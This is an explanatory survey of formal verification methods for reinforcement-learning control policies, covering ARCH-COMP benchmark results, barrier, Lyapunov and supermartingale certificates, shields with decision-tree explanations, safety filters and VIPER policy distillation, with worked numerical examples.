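ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify physical systems, has a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on the category's 12 benchmarks. In one benchmark, which resembles a small version of the Goal task, a robot must get past a square obstacle and be in the goal area after 6 seconds. The benchmark comes with two policies trained by RL, one in the ordinary way and the other with each state treated as a small set of possible states.

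The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary policy and 2 seconds for the other. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN, split the starting area into 640 pieces for the ordinary policy and 25 for the other. JuliaReach could verify only the other policy. Choosing a suitable training method can therefore make it much easier to prove a policy safe. All these proofs cover a robot that starts at rest, facing a fixed direction, within a square 0.2 units wide.

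A spacecraft docking task, also with an RL-trained policy, has the longest time window, 40 seconds. Neither CORA nor JuliaReach could determine whether the policy was safe in the original task. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's reachable sets grew too large to be useful. JuliaReach succeeded only with half the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety rule, which allows higher speeds farther from the target and is the only nonlinear rule in the competition.

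### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A certificate assigns a number to every state, and its conditions concern only how that number changes from one step to the next. If the conditions hold in every state, they prove a claim about runs of any length, so there is no need to trace the runs.

A barrier function keeps runs on the safe side of a boundary. It is zero or negative in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state, and no step leads from a state where it is zero or negative to one where it is positive. A run therefore never crosses the boundary. For a car driving towards a wall, a suitable function is the braking distance minus the distance to the wall:

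speed² / (2 × braking deceleration) − distance.

A car travelling at 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 10 metres to stop. At this speed, the function is zero 10 metres from the wall, so the policy must brake there. A rule that only forbade driving forwards at the wall itself would apply too late to prevent a crash.

A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at a chosen state. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) compares it to stored energy, which is lowest at the resting point and falls along every run towards it. A pendulum with friction, for example, loses energy until it hangs still. A Lyapunov function can also show safety because its value never rises during a run, so a run that starts at 3 can never reach a state with a value of 4.

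### A certificate for random environments

Few policies can promise perfect safety when the environment is partly random. A supermartingale certificate allows its value to rise on some steps, provided that it does not rise on average. Probability theorists use the word *supermartingale* for a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value. For safety, the certificate is a function V with three properties:

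- V(s) ≥ 0 in every state s.
- V(s) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state.
- E[V(next state)] ≤ V(s) in every state that is not unsafe.

The average in the third condition is over all the randomness in the policy and the environment. Together the conditions imply that

P(the run ever reaches an unsafe state) ≤ V(starting state).

The proof treats each run as frozen once it reaches an unsafe state. V still doesn't rise on average, so its expected value after t steps is at most V(starting state). Let pₜ be the probability that the run has reached an unsafe state by step t. At step t, V is at least 1 in the runs that have done so and at least 0 in all others, so its expected value is at least pₜ. Therefore pₜ is at most V(starting state). This holds for every t, so the same bound applies to the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

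This result is Ville's inequality. It resembles Markov's inequality but covers the whole run instead of a single moment. If the starting state is random, as in the Goal task, the bound is the average of V over the starting states. It limits the probability of any violation, whereas a CMDP limits the average cost.

Some systems have no useful certificate for an unlimited run, because a small risk at every step eventually adds up to near certainty. A weaker condition lets V rise by up to c per step on average. The risk over T steps is then at most V(starting state) + c × T. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, c = 0.00001 adds one percentage point to the bound, while c = 0.001 adds 100 and makes the bound useless.

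### A random walk with a known answer

Consider a walk over the whole numbers from 0 to 10. At each step it moves up with probability 0.4 and down with probability 0.6, and it stops at either end. State 10 is unsafe. A suitable certificate is

V(s) = 1.5ˢ / 1.5¹⁰.

It is never negative and equals 1 at state 10. A step up multiplies it by 1.5 and a step down divides it by 1.5, so its expected next value is

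0.4 × 1.5 × V(s) + 0.6 × V(s) / 1.5 = 0.6 × V(s) + 0.4 × V(s) = V(s).

All three conditions hold. From state 2, the chance of ever reaching 10 is at most 1 / 1.5⁸, or about 3.9%.

The exact risk for this walk is

(1.5ˢ − 1) / (1.5¹⁰ − 1),

which is about 2.2% from state 2. The bound is higher because V is still 0.017 at state 0, where the walk has stopped and the true risk is zero. A certificate can be much looser than this. The function that equals 1 everywhere meets all three conditions but shows only that the risk is at most 100%.

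Certificates are most valuable for rare failures. If the unsafe state were 40 instead of 10, with V rescaled to match, the bound from state 2 would be about 1 in 4.9 million. Supporting the same claim at 95% confidence by testing would take around 15 million runs without a failure. Checking the certificate takes one calculation for each of the 39 states between the ends.

### The learner and the verifier

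For most neural policies nobody can write down a certificate by hand, so a program has to search for one. The usual method trains a second neural network to serve as the certificate:

1. A program called the learner trains the network on a sample of states, with a penalty wherever a condition fails. For the third condition, the penalty could be max(0, E[V(next state)] − V(s)).
2. A verifier searches the whole state space for a violation.
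3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its data and trains again.
4. If it proves that there are no violations, the network is a certificate.

The loop may never succeed. The method in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022) stops after a time limit and returns no policy. A failed search does not show that a policy is unsafe, because the learner may have missed a certificate that exists.

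To cover a continuous state space, the verifier can divide it into cells and test the centre of each with a safety margin. Let g(s) be the average change in V from state s to the next. If g changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every point in a cell is within r of its centre, then the third condition holds throughout the cell whenever

g(centre) ≤ −L × r.

With L = 5 and r = 0.01, V must fall by at least 0.05 on average at the centre. A function that only just meets the condition, like the one for the random walk, would fail this test. The learner therefore has to find a function that falls by more than the condition requires.

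A cell may fail the test only because of the margin, so the verifier in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) can divide the cell more finely. If the verifier finds a definite violation instead, it sends the violating points back to the learner.

In both methods, the learner also changes the policy while it trains the certificate. This makes a proof easier to find, but the proof covers the changed policy. Benchmark scores for the original policy no longer apply, so a developer has to measure reward and cost again.

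Abate's *Neural Proofs* reports no new experiments but shows how widely the loop applies. Each kind of requirement has a proof rule, a theorem stating which conditions a certificate must meet. There are rules for staying safe with a given probability, for reaching a goal while avoiding danger, and for returning to a place repeatedly. A developer can use the same loop for a different requirement by changing the penalties and the verifier's conditions. For many rules, researchers have not shown that every policy meeting the requirement has a certificate, so the loop may be searching for a certificate that does not exist.

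### Turning a value function into a certificate

PPO-Lagrangian trains networks to predict future reward and cost. These networks estimate what RL researchers call *value functions*, which might also serve as certificates. For example, the random walk's exact risk is a value function because it equals the expected reward when the walk receives 1 for reaching state 10 and 0 otherwise. This function meets all three conditions and gives the tightest possible bound.

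RL programs often discount future costs, which breaks the third condition. If each step of delay multiplies a cost by γ, the value of a state is γ times the expected value of the next one, so the expected value rises by a factor of 1/γ at every step. A developer therefore can't use the cost network from PPO-Lagrangian unchanged as a certificate.

Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, solve this by rewarding success instead of counting failures. They prove that, with a suitable reward,

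W(s) = C − value(s)

is a certificate, where C is the highest total reward possible.

In a simple case, the policy collects a reward of 1 for each step in a goal area that it never leaves. With γ = 0.99, C is 100. The value is 100 in the goal area, 99 one step away and 98.01 two steps away, so W is 0, 1 and 1.99 respectively. The same discounting that spoiled the cost network makes W fall as the policy approaches the goal.

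The theorems cover every requirement that linear temporal logic can express, such as "reach zone b and never enter a hole", in both finite and continuous state spaces. The method adds a small record of progress to the state, such as whether the robot has reached b or fallen into a hole. W must decrease by at least a fixed amount, on average, in every situation that should not last forever. W can't go below zero, so no such situation can last forever. A fall into a hole is permanent, so W would have to keep decreasing for the rest of the run. A valid certificate therefore shows that the policy avoids holes with probability 1.

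Abate and colleagues offer two ways to design the reward. The first may require knowing which areas the policy never leaves after entering them, which is generally unrealistic to compute. The second needs only the requirement, but it discounts some steps and not others. They do not yet know how well the second works with ordinary RL training.

They tested both designs on a slippery maze of 20 by 20 cells. A move went in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6. For each of eight requirements, they took one policy that always met it and one that sometimes failed, calculated the value functions exactly and checked the certificate conditions in every reachable state. The conditions held for all eight good policies and failed for all eight bad ones. PRISM, an established program for calculating probabilities in finite models, confirmed that the good policies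 succeeded with probability 1. The bad ones succeeded with probabilities between 2% and 83%.

This clearly confirms the theory, but it is far from a practical check on a neural policy. PRISM can calculate the risk in such a maze directly, so the certificates added no new information about these policies. In a continuous environment, a neural network would have to estimate the value function, and its errors could violate the conditions even for a perfect policy. How to find and correct such errors is an open question.

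The theorems also cover only policies that succeed with probability 1, so a policy that fails once in a million runs gets no certificate and no bound on its risk. The method requires a set of states that runs never leave, which is itself hard to find.

One great advantage, though, is that if W passes the check, the guarantee holds however W was produced. So a developer can use a rough value estimate as a first guess for W without trusting the RL program that made it. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) instead uses value estimates to decide when a fallback controller should take over, but it assumes that the fallback provably reaches the goal.

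### A proof about the wrong model

Calculating E[V(next state)] requires knowing how likely each next state is. The 3.9% bound on the risk from state 2 is correct for a random walk that moves up with probability 0.4. If the probability is really 0.45, the true risk is 7.7%, about twice the bound.

The ARCH-COMP results show that the verdict on a system can change with the model used. In one task, a network must bring a pendulum into a given range of angles within half a second and keep it there for another half second. Three tools assumed that the network updates its force every 0.05 seconds, and all three proved that it succeeds. The fourth, immrax, assumed continuous updates and found a run that fails. Another task uses a closed-loop version of VCAS, in which the aircraft climbs or descends. From one starting speed, CORA proved the system safe if the pilot accelerates moderately, but found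 a violation if the pilot makes the worst permitted choice.

Observing the real system for longer can't fully replace a model. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that samples alone cannot generally certify that a policy reaches its goal with probability 1. However many steps a developer records, a step too rare to appear among them could lead to a trap.

A certificate becomes possible again if the probability of every possible step has a known lower limit. For example, if every step that can happen from a state has a probability of at least 1%, the chance that 1,000 observations of that state all miss a particular step is about 1 in 23,000. The developer still has to justify the 1% limit, which observations alone can't do.

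### Checking a learned certificate at scale

A network trained as a certificate proves nothing until a verifier has checked it. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), this is because approximation errors can break a condition at states between those used for training. Marzari and colleagues say that learned certificates shift the burden of verification but do not remove it. The check is harder than proving a property of the policy network alone, because the third condition combines the policy, the environment and the certificate network.

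Grids become unmanageable as the number of dimensions grows. With 100 intervals per dimension, a two-dimensional state space has 10,000 cells and a six-dimensional one has a trillion. Even ten intervals for each of the Point robot's 60 sensor readings would give 10⁶⁰ cells. Solvers that avoid grids scale poorly to large networks. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) notes that mixed-integer programming, one such approach, produces problems that grow quickly with the network's width and depth.

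Some methods reduce computation by checking the conditions only at randomly drawn states or runs. They then calculate how confident a developer can be in the result. This guarantee is weaker than a proof, and it applies only if the situations the policy later encounters are drawn in the same way as the samples. A developer should therefore state whether a certificate comes from a verifier or from sampling.

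### What ARCH-COMP offers

There is no standard benchmark for proofs over whole runs, so researchers can choose systems that suit their own method. The nearest substitute is ARCH-COMP. In its neural network category, the organisers run all four tools on the same hardware and publish the code. For 2026 they kept the 12 benchmarks from 2025 to measure progress. JuliaReach's time on a double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, but the returning tools settled essentially the same cases as before.

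The benchmarks are small. No network has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and most time windows are 10 seconds or less. The organisers describe the requirements in plain text because closed-loop problems have no shared file format like VNN-LIB, and they don't rank the tools. The tools also don't always solve the same problem, as with the pendulum.

These benchmarks also contain no probabilities, so they can't test a supermartingale certificate's bound on risk. A separate ARCH-COMP category covers random systems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 benchmarks, including a heated tank, automated anaesthesia and package delivery. Eight have a fixed time limit and four run indefinitely. One new entry, PRoTECT, was the first tool to offer barrier certificates for random systems. It searches for polynomial certificates and can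 report a lower bound on the probability of staying safe.

Comparisons in that category are still at an early stage. Many of the tools could previously handle only different benchmarks, so the organisers added simplified ones that more tools could attempt. The category did not run in 2024, and none of the eight articles in EasyChair's 2026 proceedings, *ARCH26*, reports on it. Its listed benchmarks are models for tools to analyse or control, not trained neural policies. A developer who wants to test a supermartingale certificate for an RL policy in a random environment will therefore find no ready-made ARCH-COMP benchmark.

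Until there is one, developers can publish the policy, the certificate network and the model of the environment together. Others could then check the conditions with their own verifier, which is usually much easier than finding a certificate.

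## Explained shields: blocking unsafe actions and showing why

A certificate covers one policy, so a developer needs a new proof whenever training changes the network. A shield works with any policy by checking each action the policy proposes and blocking those that carry too much risk, so a developer can use it during training as well as afterwards. Most shields are lookup tables too large for anyone to read through. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) converts them into small decision trees meant to show a user why the shield blocked an action.

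### From a model to a list of permitted actions

To build a shield, a developer needs a safety property, such as "never enter a hazard", and a model of the environment. The model is normally a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states and actions and gives the probability of each next state. It has to include only the features that matter for safety. For a car on a highway, these might be its lane, speed and distances to other cars.

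A program then calculates the lowest achievable risk from each state. This is the probability of violating the property within h steps if the policy always takes the safest action. The risk of a single action is the average risk of the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(next state | s, a) × risk(next state, h − 1).

The risk of a state is the risk of its safest action. The program starts with a risk of 1 in unsafe states and 0 everywhere else, then applies the formula h times. For runs of unlimited length, it continues until the numbers stop changing.

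Suppose a robot near a hazard can drive forwards or turn. Either action may take it onto a slippery patch, where even the safest driving ends in the hazard half the time. Everywhere else the risk is zero. Driving forwards leads to the patch with probability 0.2, so its risk is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Turning leads there with probability 0.04, so its risk is 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield blocks driving forwards and allows turning.

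Computer scientists call this kind of calculation probabilistic model checking. PRISM and Storm are general programs for it, and TEMPEST also builds the shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the limited use of shields to the expertise and engineering effort needed to build the models. It presents TempestPy, which connects TEMPEST to Gymnasium, a standard interface for RL environments. The paper also supplies ready-made models for a set of small grid worlds, but anyone with a different environment still has to write a model for it.

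### Small risks add up

A shield that limits the risk of each action can still allow a higher risk over a whole run. The calculated risk of an action assumes that the policy takes only the safest actions afterwards, but the shield doesn't enforce this. At the next step, it will permit another risky action if that action is also within the threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, a robot that takes a permitted 5% risk ten times in a row has about a 40% chance of an accident.

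*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in practice. One common shield design blocks an action only if it raises the risk by more than a set tolerance. In a power-management task, with an agent trained to ignore safety, this shield blocked nothing, and the probability of failure was 0.479, compared with intended limits of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 for the whole run. A new shield that accounts for earlier choices met all three limits. At the strictest limit, it allowed 79% of the agent's choices, compared with 77% for a shield that permits only the safest actions.

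Heck and colleagues also prove that when some risk is acceptable, no shield of this type can both guarantee safety and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into a left or a right corridor, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on total risk is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one corridor, left or right, has a risk of 0.5 and is acceptable, but one that takes it in both has a risk of 1. When the robot is in the left corridor, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right one, so it must either risk interfering with a safe policy or risk permitting an unsafe one.

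One remedy is to give each step its own risk allowance, as *RECREG* does. It proves that the whole run's risk stays within ε if the allowances add up to at most ε and the fallback policy itself meets that limit from the start. This can be very strict, because dividing a total of 5% equally over 1,000 steps leaves 0.005% per step.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), the policy instead sets how its remaining allowance is divided among the possible next states. In the corridor example, it could assign 1 to the left corridor and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5. The shield then permits the fatal action on the left and blocks it on the right. Because the policy sets this division in advance, the shield no longer has to guess, and every safe policy remains available. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*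 (2025) offers a similar guarantee during learning and testing when the developer knows the safety-relevant probabilities.

The difficulty disappears if the limit is zero and the task can be done without any risk, because then there are no small risks to add up.

### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

A shield that rejects an action must also determine what happens instead. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Krasowski, Thumm and others, distinguishes three methods for doing this. Suppose a steering command can lie between −1 and 1, only values from −0.5 to 0.5 are safe, and the policy would output 0.8 without a shield.

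- Replacement discards 0.8 and substitutes a safe action, which may be a random value from the safe range or a fixed fallback such as braking.
- Projection uses the nearest safe value, 0.5.
- Masking lets the policy choose only from safe actions. If the actions form a list, the program sets the probability of each unsafe one to zero. For continuous commands, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the whole range to fit the safe one, so 0.8 becomes 0.4. A harmless 0.4 also becomes 0.2.

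They compared the methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They ran each method with five algorithm set-ups, two of them versions of PPO, and ten seeds. All three methods prevented every violation, while the unprotected algorithms still had some after training had converged. On the quadrotor, the harder task, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least.

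With projection, small rounding errors sometimes left the search for the nearest safe action without a solution. Projection also tends to push the system to the edge of its safe region, where few safe actions remain at the next step. The weaker result for masking may not apply to other versions of masking, since the version tested works only if the safe range is centred within the full range.

Results also depended on how the policy learned from interventions. Subtracting a penalty from the reward at each intervention gave the best results for both replacement and projection, with average rewards above those of the unprotected algorithms. Training on the executed action instead of the proposed one helped projection but hurt replacement. PPO was especially sensitive to this choice because it is designed to learn from data generated by the current policy. Developers who report results with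 a shield should therefore say which action the program recorded. Two small stabilisation tasks are not enough to show that replacement is generally best, and Krasowski and colleagues call for tests on more complex tasks.

### When a safety filter costs no reward

Control engineers call a similar component a *safety filter*, which usually works on continuous states instead of a finite model. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance, although many researchers have assumed that such filters hold learning back.

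Their definition of a perfect filter starts with the largest set of safe states in which the system can remain forever. The filter changes an action only if that action could take the system out of this set. The theorem also requires that:

- every training episode starts inside the set;
- rewards are bounded, and the rules of the environment do not change over time;
- the same filter stays in place after training.

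If the learning algorithm converges to the best policy in the filtered environment, that policy and its filter together achieve as much reward as the best policy that never fails. This is because passing every possible action through the filter produces exactly the set of safe actions, so the best filtered action is also the best safe action.

The theorem compares the filtered policy only with other policies that never fail. A policy allowed to pass through hazards could still earn more reward. The theorem also doesn't cover an overcautious filter, which may rule out the best safe policy.

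Oh and colleagues tested the idea with the Car robot on two modified Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In Goal, it had to reach a fixed target without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In Circle, it had to drive fast around a circle without crossing a wall. Exact methods for calculating the safe set work for at most about six continuous dimensions, but these tasks have 72 and 40 observations, so the team trained a fallback policy and a second network that estimates whether a state is safe.

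One filter relied on the second network's estimate. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could come safely to a near stop. With five seeds per task, the simulating filter had no violations. The estimating filter had some, but fewer than CPO or unfiltered soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard RL algorithm. Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the final rewards of both baselines. On Circle, the car learned faster and earned a higher reward with the simulating filter than with unfiltered SAC, probably because it wasted less time on unsafe driving.

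These results support the theorem but don't test it exactly, because neither filter was perfect. The count of zero violations covers only the task policy's training. The fallback policy had already trained for 2 million steps, 20 times the 100,000 steps used to compare methods on Goal. A real car would also need a reliable model of its own motion so that the filter could look ahead.

### Four risk classes and three levels of explanation

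None of this tells a user why the shield has stepped in. Rieder and colleagues begin by sorting states into four classes:

- *safe*, if every action's risk is within the threshold;
- *critical*, if some actions are within the threshold and others are above it;
- *dangerous*, if every action is above the threshold but no violation has happened yet;
- *unsafe*, if a violation has already happened.

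The robot with risks of 0.10 and 0.02 is in a critical state when the threshold is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.01, the same state would be dangerous, and the shield would allow only turning, the less risky action, even though its risk of 0.02 exceeds the threshold.

The explanations use decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Before deployment, a program builds one tree that assigns every state to its class. When a user asks about a critical or dangerous state, another tree shows which actions the shield permits there. If the user asks why the shield blocked an action, the program draws a tree of the action's possible consequences, assuming the policy takes only the safest actions afterwards.

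For example, a car is 4 metres behind an object and the driver asks why it can't keep its speed. The state tree classifies the situation as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The action tree shows that only braking is safe at distances under 5 metres. The consequence tree shows that keeping the current speed would bring the car within 2 metres of the object, where even braking would be too late.

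Probabilities make the last step harder. In Frozen Lake, a grid world, an agent must cross slippery ice to a goal without falling into a hole. Each move has a 0.05 probability of going in the wrong direction, and the shield's threshold is 0.075. At one position the shield blocks a move north. The consequence tree lists paths into a hole whose probabilities total 0.08, above the threshold.

This figure is only a minimum, because the program adds the most likely failing paths one by one and stops once their total probability passes the threshold. A user can therefore check that the move breaks the rule, but can't tell from the tree how dangerous it is. Printing the full risk beside the tree would fix this, and the program has already calculated it to build the shield.

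### How much smaller the trees are

Rieder and colleagues measured size by counting the entries in the shield's table and the nodes (questions or answers) in each tree. They used four versions of a highway task and two of a task in which an aircraft must follow the centreline of a taxiway. The last column below gives the combined size of the state tree and an average action tree, which together explain one situation.

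| Task | Shield entries | Single tree | State tree | Average action tree | State + action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 | 42 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 | 19.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 | 102.1 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 | 27 |
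| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 | 38 |

Most of the reduction in size comes from replacing the table with a tree. For the largest shield, a single tree is about 400 times smaller than the table, and splitting the explanation into two levels makes it about five times smaller again. The split also reduces the size with two lanes and variable speed. With fixed speeds, the two trees together are slightly larger than the single tree. In taxiing, the split saves 12 nodes in one version and adds one node in the other.

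Some action trees are much larger than the average. With two lanes and variable speed, one has 81 nodes, while the others are small. A user who needs that tree has to read 90 nodes in total, not many fewer than the single tree's 113. The appendix gives different sizes for the largest highway task, with just under 70 nodes in the state tree and an average of 36 in the action trees. The total is similar, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

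Tree size depends on the layout of the environment as well as its scale. In random Frozen Lake grids of up to 50 by 50 squares, the trees stayed small when holes covered about 4% of the ice but grew when holes covered 20%. This is because a square surrounded by several holes is often dangerous rather than critical, and the tree needs more questions to separate the two classes.

### Node counts and human understanding

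The experiments measure interpretability only by node count, so they show that the explanations are compact but not that they help people. Rieder and colleagues leave a user study to future work. Researchers could show participants a new situation and ask which actions the shield will block, then compare those who had the two-level explanation with those who had the single tree or no explanation.

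A smaller tree isn't necessarily easier to understand, because some questions are much harder than others. In Frozen Lake, a question may concern the distance to the nearest hole, which anyone can see on the map. In the highway task, one of the quantities is

distance − (own speed + increase − other car's speed) − 20,

which gives the room left before the car breaks its 20-metre safety distance if it accelerates. A question about this quantity counts as one node, however long a passenger needs to work out what it means.

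People also supplied these quantities by hand. The method can build trees from the raw features alone, but the small trees rely heavily on well-chosen added quantities, so their sizes partly reflect the skill of the person who set up the problem. For the largest highway task, Rieder and colleagues say that one more hand-made quantity would drastically shrink the state tree but require more detailed knowledge of driving. They hope to generate such quantities automatically.

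An advantage of the method is that the state tree puts every state in the model into the correct class, so the explanation does not simplify what the shield does.

The trees explain only the shield, not the neural network that chooses among the permitted actions. If the shield allows a car both to stay in its lane and to overtake, the trees don't explain why the network picks one over the other. In a safe state, where the shield permits every action, they can't be used to predict what the car will do next. Explaining the network's choices requires a method aimed at the policy, such as VIPER, which replaces the network with a tree.

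### When the model is wrong

The shield for the largest highway task had a threshold of zero, so it should have prevented every crash. A small number still happened while a policy was training with the shield, which Rieder and colleagues attribute to inaccuracies in the model. The explanations come from the same model, so they share its inaccuracies. A user could follow every step of a tree to the conclusion that an action is safe, and the car could still crash.

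The team could not train policies for taxiing because the simulator's code is not public, so the experiments show the size of the taxiing shields but not how well they work with a learning agent.

Developers often have to estimate a model's probabilities from data. Suppose a developer tries an action 50 times and sees one failure. The best single estimate of its risk is 2%, so a shield with a threshold of 5% would allow the action. But a 95% confidence interval for the risk extends to about 11%. With 100 failures in 5,000 tries, the estimate is still 2%, but the upper end of the interval falls to about 2.4%.

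Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build shields from such intervals. Their method assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals, so it would block the action after 50 tries and allow it after 5,000. In practice the intervals must be wider than in this example, because the stated confidence must hold for all the probabilities in the model at once.

They compared these cautious shields with shields built from single estimates, using two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and the game Pacman. The number of samples per action in each state ranged from 10 to 20,000. With small and moderate samples, the shields built from single estimates often missed the required safety level, though they frequently earned high rewards. The cautious shields met it throughout, but earned less reward when data were scarce. On one version of Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty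 that the method could not produce a shield.

Each safety figure came from only 15 test episodes, averaged over three seeds, so the experiments could reveal large failures but not small ones. The method also needs a simulator that can run every action in every state many times. More samples would not help if the model's states left out something important, such as whether the floor is wet.

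## VIPER: turning a neural policy into a decision tree

Rieder and colleagues use decision trees to explain a shield, but a tree can also replace the neural policy itself. Distillation means training a simpler model to copy a more complex one. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced a distillation method called VIPER in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They mainly wanted a policy that a program could verify quickly, which is not quite the same as one that people can read.

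### How the tree learns

VIPER needs a trained network, the teacher, and an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the teacher. It works in rounds:

1. The teacher plays a batch of episodes in the first round. In later rounds, the latest tree plays.
2. For every state visited, the program records the action that the teacher would choose there.
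3. It adds these records to the data from earlier rounds.
4. It draws a sample from all the data, favouring states where a wrong action would be expensive.
5. It fits a new decision tree to the sample with CART, a standard tree-building algorithm.

VIPER returns the tree that did best in tests. The tree has to choose the actions itself during training because an imperfect copy drifts into situations that the network avoids. For example, a robot that turns slightly late ends up closer to hazards than the network ever did, and records of the network's runs would not show how to get away from them.

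The weight of a state in step 4 is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the expected future reward if the teacher chooses. Suppose a robot on open floor can expect 10 for driving on, 9.8 for turning left and 9.7 for turning right. The weight is 0.3. Beside a hazard, it can expect 10 for turning left, 9 for turning right and 1 for driving on, so the weight is 9. VIPER draws the second state 30 times as often as the first.

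If 97 of 100 recorded states are on open floor, a tree that always chooses to keep driving is right 97% of the time. In the weighted sample, states beside hazards make up 48% of the data, so the same tree is wrong almost half the time. The weighting formula is crude because it uses the worst action even if the tree would never choose it.

The Q estimates that VIPER uses for its weights also have to include harm. PPO-Lagrangian keeps reward and cost separate, so weights based on reward alone would ignore hazards. A developer could first subtract λ times the expected future cost from the expected future reward. For teachers that don't estimate Q, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. The weight then measures how strongly the network prefers some actions to others, which may differ from how serious a mistake would be.

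### Pong and cart-pole

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the Atari game Pong, a toy version of Pong, balancing a pole on a cart, and half-cheetah, a simulated running robot.

| Task | Nodes in tree | Score of tree | Score of teacher | Proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Small input changes don't alter the action, at five states |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | Never loses, after a repair |
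| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 | Pole stays up for the first ten steps |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

The weighting made the trees much smaller. DAGGER, an older method that follows the same procedure without weights, needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score on Atari Pong.

In toy Pong, a wall replaces the opponent, and the player loses if the paddle misses the ball at the bottom of the screen. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a ball starting in the top half always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument would then apply after each return, so the tree would never lose.

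The solver Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and can miss it. The tree had a perfect score over 50 test games, so testing had not revealed the fault. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One adds a question at the top of the tree that leads to a safer action in this situation, and the other makes the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The longer paddle changes the game instead of the policy, and engineers can sometimes make similar changes to real equipment.

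The other proofs are narrower. The cart-pole proof covers ten steps of a 200-step episode and uses simplified equations of motion. On Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues had no model of the game, so they could only check how far the inputs could change before the tree's action changed. Each check took under three seconds per state. Reluplex, the verifier from the ACAS Xu studies, took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the same states and timed out after an hour at the fifth. It checked a separately trained network, so the comparison is rough.

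### A proof about the tree covers only the tree

The fault in toy Pong was in the tree. The network handled that starting position correctly, but Bastani and colleagues point out that they could not know whether the network failed elsewhere. Their proof covers only the repaired tree, so it is useful only if the robot runs the tree, which then needs its own benchmark results.

A good tree may also be hard to find. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns that the distilled policy performs badly when a tree cannot approximate the teacher well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size.

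A policy can be quick to verify and still be hard for people to understand. The 769-node Pong tree has 384 questions and 385 possible answers. If the tree is balanced, each decision takes about nine questions, so a reader could trace one move but could hardly keep the whole policy in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot carry out the computations of such deep trees. The paper is part of research on programmatic policies, which are written as code that a person can read and change.

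Pruning can shorten an existing tree. The method in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) tries one simplification at a time, runs the shortened policy, and keeps the change only if a statistical test indicates that performance has not become unacceptably worse. For a safe RL policy, the test would need to cover cost as well as reward.

### Searching the network for breakpoints

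The alternative is to keep the network and analyze it directly. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) introduces Reinfier, a tool that uses existing network verifiers to find *breakpoints*, the values at which a property changes from true to false.

The user writes a property with one number left open, such as "if a hazard is closer than x, never drive forwards". Reinfier tests both ends of a range for x. If the verifier proves the property at one end and refutes it at the other, Reinfier tests the middle and continues with the half that contains the change. About 14 further tests narrow a range of 99 units to 0.01. This search can miss a failure inside the range if the property holds at both ends, so Reinfier can also step through the whole range, which takes longer.

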